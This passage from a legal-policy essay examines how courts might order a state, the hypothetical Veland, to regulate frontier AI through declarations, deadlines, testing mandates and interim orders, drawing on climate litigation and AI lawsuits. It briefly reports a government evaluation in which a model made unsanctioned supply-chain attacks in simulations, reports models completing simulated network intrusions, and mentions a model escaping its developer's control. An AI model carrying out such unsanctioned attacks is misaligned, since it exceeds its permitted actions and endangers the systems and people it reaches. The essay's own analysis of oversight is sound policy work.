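American claimants have mostly sued developers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 12 November four non-profit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in California, asking a judge to stop them developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). A judge can decide such a case without considering what the state owes its residents, so these suits offer little guidance on orders against governments. The sample orders below are invented, and the predictions about them are extrapolated from the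 climate cases.

### A state with promises but no rules

Suppose a country called Veland hosts one frontier developer. The European Convention on Human Rights binds Veland, but it is outside the EU, so it cannot argue that the AI Act prevents it from regulating frontier AI itself. Its prime minister once promised parliament that independent experts would have 30 days to test every new frontier model before release. The government never made this testing compulsory. The developer usually lets the experts test its models, but it can refuse.

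The United States has a similar arrangement. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Cybersecurity and Reactions From the Trump Administration* describes a June 2026 executive order that lets developers give the government access to models before release but does not require them to.

An association of residents sues Veland, and the judges agree that the state does too little to protect people. For simplicity, Veland has a single court that can issue every kind of order.

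| Form | Sample order |
|---|---|
| Declaration | Veland is breaching its duty to protect life because no binding rules govern the frontier models developed on its territory. |
| Quashing | The minister's refusal of 3 May to propose binding rules has no legal effect, and the minister must decide on the request again. |
| Deadline order | The Product Safety Act is unconstitutional insofar as it lacks rules for frontier models, but it remains in force until parliament amends it, which parliament must do within 18 months. |
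| Quantified order | Within 12 months, the state must ensure that independent experts test every frontier model for at least 30 days before release. |
| Target-setting order | Within nine months, the state must set binding limits on the dangers that frontier models may pose, and publish its reasons for choosing them. |
| Supervision with a penalty | The state must report its progress to the court every three months, and owes 5 million euros for each quarter in which the court finds it behind schedule. |

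### How each order could fail

To grant the declaration, the judges must find that the state knew or ought to have known of a serious danger and failed to take reasonable precautions. The prime minister's promise helps the claimants because it shows that the government thought testing necessary. The declaration doesn't require anyone to act, and there is nothing to check afterwards. A government that already wants a law could use the ruling to win over a reluctant parliament, but one that doesn't could announce a consultation and do nothing more.

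A court can quash only an existing decision, and Veland has no plan or permit to quash. The residents can create a decision as French claimants do, by asking the minister for rules and challenging the refusal. The judges must then find a fault in that refusal, for example that the minister never looked at the experts' test results. If they quash it, the minister has to decide again, and anyone can check whether this has happened. But the minister may read the results and refuse again with better reasons, and the residents would then have to return to court having gained little from the first case.

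A deadline order is directed at parliament. Since Veland has no AI statute, the judges have to find fault with a general statute and hold that the constitution obliges parliament to cover this danger in it. They also have to keep the existing statute in force if parliament misses the deadline, because otherwise its safety rules for toys and electric heaters would lapse. Parliament then faces no penalty for being late, as in South Korea. Checking whether parliament has passed an amendment is easy, but parliament could satisfy the order's wording with a clause telling developers to "take appropriate care".

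A quantified order that limits the danger itself, say to at most one catastrophe in 10,000 years, would require evidence that nobody has. The 30 days of testing are easier to defend because the number comes from the government. But courts do not normally hold a government to a political promise, and the Dutch judges used the state's abandoned target only as evidence. To order the 30 days, Veland's judges would have to find that some testing is the minimum any responsible state would require, and that the government cannot explain why less than 30 days would be enough.

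The state would have to act, probably through a statute that gives the experts a right of access. An inspector could check compliance by comparing two dates for each model. But the order would only require a number of days of testing, and would not regulate the quality of the tests or what happens after them. Two junior testers with limited access could meet the 30-day requirement. Even if the experts found a grave danger on day 29, the developer could still release the model on day 31.

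The target-setting order requires the least knowledge of AI from the judges. As in the Bonaire case, they only have to find that the state has not shown that its present policy is adequate. The government then has to choose and explain the limits, with parliament's help if they need a statute. It will be clear after nine months whether the government has set limits, but another lawsuit may be needed to settle whether they are strict enough. The government could comply most easily by copying the thresholds in the developer's safety framework. The developer already meets those, so nothing would change, and the government could say it had followed the country's leading experts. A court could make this harder by requiring the state to have the limits reviewed by people the developer does not pay.

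Supervision and a penalty have to accompany one of the other orders. The judges would want a reason to distrust the state, and its failure to keep its promise about testing is one. The state would have to submit reports, which the judges would check, perhaps with help from their own expert. For each quarter in which the state failed to comply, the judges could send the penalty to university laboratories that test AI models, to fund some of the work the state had failed to arrange. Five million euros is trivial for a government but could employ several dozen researchers for a year. The main danger is that the judges mistake reported activity, such as meetings and drafts, for protection.

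### If a statute requires a safety plan

In a variation that changes one fact, parliament passed an act two years ago requiring the minister to publish a national AI safety plan every two years. The plan must specify how Veland will keep the risks from frontier models "acceptably low". The minister has published twenty pages, praising voluntary testing and promising to "explore options with industry".

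| Form | Without the act | With the act |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The court must find a breach of human rights | The court can find a breach of the act, which is easier |
| Quashing | The court can cancel only a refusal to act | The court can cancel the plan |
| Deadline order | Parliament must amend a general statute | Usually unnecessary; the court can order the minister to publish an overdue plan |
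| Quantified order | The only usable number is the 30 days | No change, because the act contains no number |
| Target-setting order | The court must derive the duty to set limits from human rights | The duty to "specify" supports the order |
| Supervision with a penalty | The court must devise its own checks | The court can check the contents and dates that the act requires |

The act helps most with quashing. A judge could apply the Irish test and ask whether an interested reader can tell from the plan how the government intends to keep the risks low. A reader of the minister's twenty pages cannot tell who will test the models, when, or what happens if a model fails. The duty to write a plan that answers these questions would fall on the minister and no longer on the state in general.

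A judge could also follow the British approach and ask what the minister knew about each measure. For climate policy, this meant an estimate in tonnes and a warning about the risk of falling short. A minister responsible for AI could ask the testers which attacks a safeguard stopped, how long they took to get around it, and whether a new model would need a different safeguard. The answers would show whether the minister had approved a safeguard that the government's own testers had broken within hours, although they could not be added up into a total risk.

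The act does not help a court decide how much risk is acceptable. A minister could describe a weak policy in great detail and pass the Irish test. The government might also persuade parliament to repeal the act, as New York's governor did with part of the state's climate law. The residents would lose little if a court quashed the plan, though, because the voluntary testing could continue while the minister wrote a new one.

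### Orders about process

A court can also tell the state which steps to take in making its policy without saying what the policy should achieve. Veland's judges might order the government to publish a risk assessment, have independent experts test models, report serious incidents, and explain any departure from expert advice. Judges generally need less restraint when reviewing procedure, as Norway's Supreme Court observed in its oil case.

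Besides informing the public, a risk assessment can serve as evidence under Article 2, where much depends on whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a danger. Once the government has published an assessment that a model could help criminals attack hospitals, it can no longer claim that it did not know. This gives officials a reason to write a bland assessment, so the order should require them to attach the test results they relied on.

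Britain shows that a government can do the testing. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, is a government body founded in 2023 that has studied more than 30 frontier systems, covering their abilities in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology. It also publishes unwelcome results. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. (In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other people then install.)

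An order to fund testing is riskier for a court than an order to have it done. Parliament decides the budget, and a judge who awards 50 million euros to a testing agency has to say which other programme should lose it. Money is also not enough, because even a well-funded agency with no right of access can test only what the developer agrees to show it or sells to the public.

Incident reporting would need a severity threshold. Florida's case against OpenAI cites news reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Most of those investigated so far were not known to have caused real-world harm. If Veland's agency received 30,000 reports a year and spent an hour on each, it would need about 19 full-time staff just to read them. A high threshold would keep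 the work manageable but leave out minor incidents that might have warned of a major one. The agency could ask for full reports on serious incidents and only monthly totals for the rest.

A court could order the government to explain any departure from its advisers' recommendations. If the testers recommended delaying a release until the developer fixed a flaw, and the minister decided not to intervene, the minister would have to publish the recommendation and the reasons for rejecting it within, say, 14 days. The published advice could later serve as evidence in court, as the Irish climate council's did. To avoid having to explain itself, a government may appoint more agreeable advisers or stop asking them awkward questions. The court can partly prevent this by letting the advisers choose their own subjects.

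A government could take all four steps and still leave people unprotected. In Britain, two court defeats led to two replacement climate plans in just over three years, with little visible effect on emissions. The case for such orders is stronger in AI, because much less is known. The Dutch government could look up its emissions when Urgenda sued it, but Veland's government may not know what its own developer's newest model can do. It needs to find out before it can adopt almost any sensible policy, and even before it can sensibly decide to do nothing.

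A court can order a state to make disclosure compulsory, but complying may require new legislation, which might not survive a legal challenge from developers. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes a warning that such laws could end up "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably" if companies keep asking judges to suspend them. In April 2026 the US Justice Department joined a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to Colorado's AI law, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The Supreme Court's recent decisions would probably also prevent American agencies from using broad existing powers to deal with new technology, according to Brookings' *As technology races forward*.

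### Capabilities that double during a lawsuit

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one of AISI's small simulated company networks. According to AISI, nobody defends these networks and the model starts with access to them. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and an attack on a second network in 3 of 10.

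No model had beaten the second network before, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat the first in 3 of 10 attempts. The networks also have no defensive tools, and there is no penalty for setting off alerts, according to AISI, so a company with good security would be a harder target. Even so, several new models can come out during a single lawsuit. The quickest climate order, in New York, took seven months from filing, and the median for the twelve rulings compared earlier is about two and a half years.

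AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded the faster trend. The table shows how many times longer the tasks would become over various periods if either trend continued.

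| Period | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 18 months, the time allowed in the Bonaire case | 4.8 times | 14 times |
| 2.5 years, the median climate suit | 13 times | 83 times |

At the faster rate, if models could do an hour of an expert's work when the residents sued, they could do two weeks of it by the time of the judgment. The two-week figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because the trend has lasted only about a year and a half and may not continue for another two and a half. The change in AISI's own estimate is more useful to a court, because it shows that an expert witness who relied on the November figure would have been badly out of date by February, long before most judges would have held a hearing.

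This affects some orders more than others. The quantified order for 30 days of testing applies to each new model, including those that did not exist when the residents sued. A limit based on the abilities of the models discussed at trial could be useless by the time it takes effect. For Veland, that is a strong reason to order lasting procedures and avoid technical details.

### Orders before the final judgment

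An interim order applies while a case is going on. Before granting one, courts commonly ask whether the claimant has a serious case, whether waiting would cause harm that a later judgment could not repair, and whether the order would do more good than harm.

On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, requested a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI building new models without independent safety guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes the motion's argument that the defendants had publicly supported such limits and "asked the government to tie them to the mast". *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models the week before the motion. The pause could make an injunction seem less urgent, but OpenAI decides for itself when its safeguards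 are good enough to resume.

The case also shows that an urgent request can take a long time to resolve. Florida first sued in June, and a federal judge sent the case back to state court only in mid-September, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The motion was still pending in mid-November, more than six weeks after Uthmeier filed it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

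To weigh the benefits and harms of a pause, a judge needs probabilities that nobody can agree on. Suppose delaying a model for three months costs 500 million euros and would prevent a catastrophe that the model might otherwise cause, at a cost of 100 billion. The pause is worth it only if the chance of the catastrophe is above 1 in 200, and respectable experts will disagree in their testimony about whether it is. A test that costs 2 million euros and would catch one in ten such dangers in time is worth ordering if the chance is above 1 in 5,000. Judges can therefore justify a cheap interim order even if they suspect that the claimants exaggerate the danger.

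In Veland, the government has no power to compel the developer, so a judge cannot order the government to do so. The judge could still order it to request access to each new model and publish, within seven days, whether the developer agreed. This would place almost no burden on the government, and a refusal by the developer would be valuable evidence at the trial.

A stronger interim order makes most sense before a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because nobody can recall downloaded copies. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. Faegre Drinker reports that in 2026 a US government directive led Anthropic to disable two models for all its customers, although the company disputed the government's reasons. The episode also suggests that a government with the right powers can act much faster than a court.

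Two other tools can save time. A court can make its final order enforceable during an appeal, as the Hague judges did in 2015 and 2026, but in New York an appeal suspended the order. A court can also set review dates in the order. Veland's judges might review the testing rules every six months, and sooner if the testers report a model with a dangerous new ability. A year would be too long to wait, because at the faster of AISI's two rates, the length of task that models can manage would more than double in six months.

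Frequent reviews take up judges' time, and each one gives the state a chance to ask for a weaker order. The French climate judges spent more than four years checking compliance with targets that had become outdated. To keep its order current, Veland's court could define a frontier model as whatever the testing agency lists each January, and specify that reviews will apply the latest list.

### Expertise and disputed harm

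Veland's lawyers would probably first quote the Indian judges' remark that AI is a technical matter for policymakers. The remark is a good objection to an order that prescribes safeguards, but a weaker one to an order to assess the danger, because a judge does not need to understand how a model works to see that nobody in government has examined it. Judges who have to assess technical evidence can also rely on official testers, as the French judges relied on the High Council on Climate.

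But Veland, the defendant, would also employ those testers. If they work for the minister, the claimants will doubt any reassuring report, and the testers may hesitate to write a damaging one. A court planning to rely on them should therefore ask who appoints them, who can dismiss them and who decides what they publish. It could also hear evidence from a tester from another country.

Lawyers also doubt that courts will act on a catastrophe that has not happened, as the headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* suggests with its answer, "Not So Fast". *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the offence of reckless endangerment could avoid this problem, because it punishes people for creating a danger even if nobody is hurt. The essay compares AI companies to a builder who uses poor materials in a bridge. The comparison is weaker than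 it looks, because engineers know the load at which a bridge of a given material will fail, and AI researchers have no comparable figures for AI systems.

The Californian claimants rely on the companies' own words. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites a warning in the company's share prospectus that insurers together might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Such statements make it hard for a company to deny that the danger is real. They are weaker evidence of how great it is, because an executive's estimate may be a guess, and companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors.

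Claimants in Veland would do better to base their case on the danger of cyberattacks than on the danger of extinction. Cyberattacks are the smaller danger, but AISI has repeatedly measured models' hacking ability, and models have already broken into real systems. A court that finds this danger proven can order the state to examine frontier models for it and for other serious dangers, without deciding whether AI could cause extinction. This would disappoint claimants who sued mainly because of extinction, but the state would need mostly the same resources to study either danger, such as access to models and skilled testers.

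### Developers abroad and rules that age

Veland's developer could respond to strict rules by moving abroad. The Dutch state raised a similar objection about emissions, and the judges could answer it with an estimate that about 12 per cent would shift abroad. There is no comparable estimate for AI, and a single company can take all of its models with it. A threat to move is more credible in response to an expensive order, such as a ban on further training, than to a month of testing. Veland can also apply its testing rules to every model offered to customers in the country, wherever the developer is based, so the developer could escape them only by giving up those customers.

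Models with downloadable weights are harder to control. In 2025, AISI found that they trailed the best models in hacking by 6 to 10 months, and it found a smaller gap in later tests on models up to February 2026. If foreign developers publish similar models within half a year, stopping the one in Veland delays the danger by only about that long. A few months can be valuable if someone makes sure that hospitals and power companies use them to repair their software.

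The Bonaire judgment suggests an order for this. Besides new emissions targets, the Hague court required a plan to protect the island from warming that the Netherlands cannot prevent alone. Veland's judges could similarly order the state to draw up and carry out a plan to protect essential services against AI-assisted attacks. The claimants would have to show that officials knew of the danger and neglected specific precautions, much as in the Russian dam cases. Courts can issue this kind of order even in the many countries that have no frontier developer, and nobody can avoid it by moving. It offers less protection against a model that escapes its developer's control, or against dangers that defenders have no good way to stop.

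The last objection is that a court might lock in bad rules. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock expect AI to be even harder to regulate well than earlier new technologies, which governments often regulated poorly. LawAI, the institute where both work, says too much regulation could stifle innovation and too little could be disastrous for public safety. A court order can make this worse, because a minister who sees that a rule no longer works may have to persuade a judge before changing it, or may keep it because that is legally safer than improving it.

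Suppose Veland's court orders tests of whether models refuse dangerous questions. Two years later, the main danger comes from models that work unsupervised for days and are rarely asked such questions. The developer passes every test and the state complies with the order, while the risk from unsupervised models grows. If the court had ordered the state to test for the most serious dangers its experts currently identify, the tests would have changed with the technology. That wording gives the government more room for excuses, and the judges will sometimes have to decide whether a change improved the tests or weakened them. They could require the agency to publish its reasons before it drops a test, and let the claimants challenge that decision within a month.
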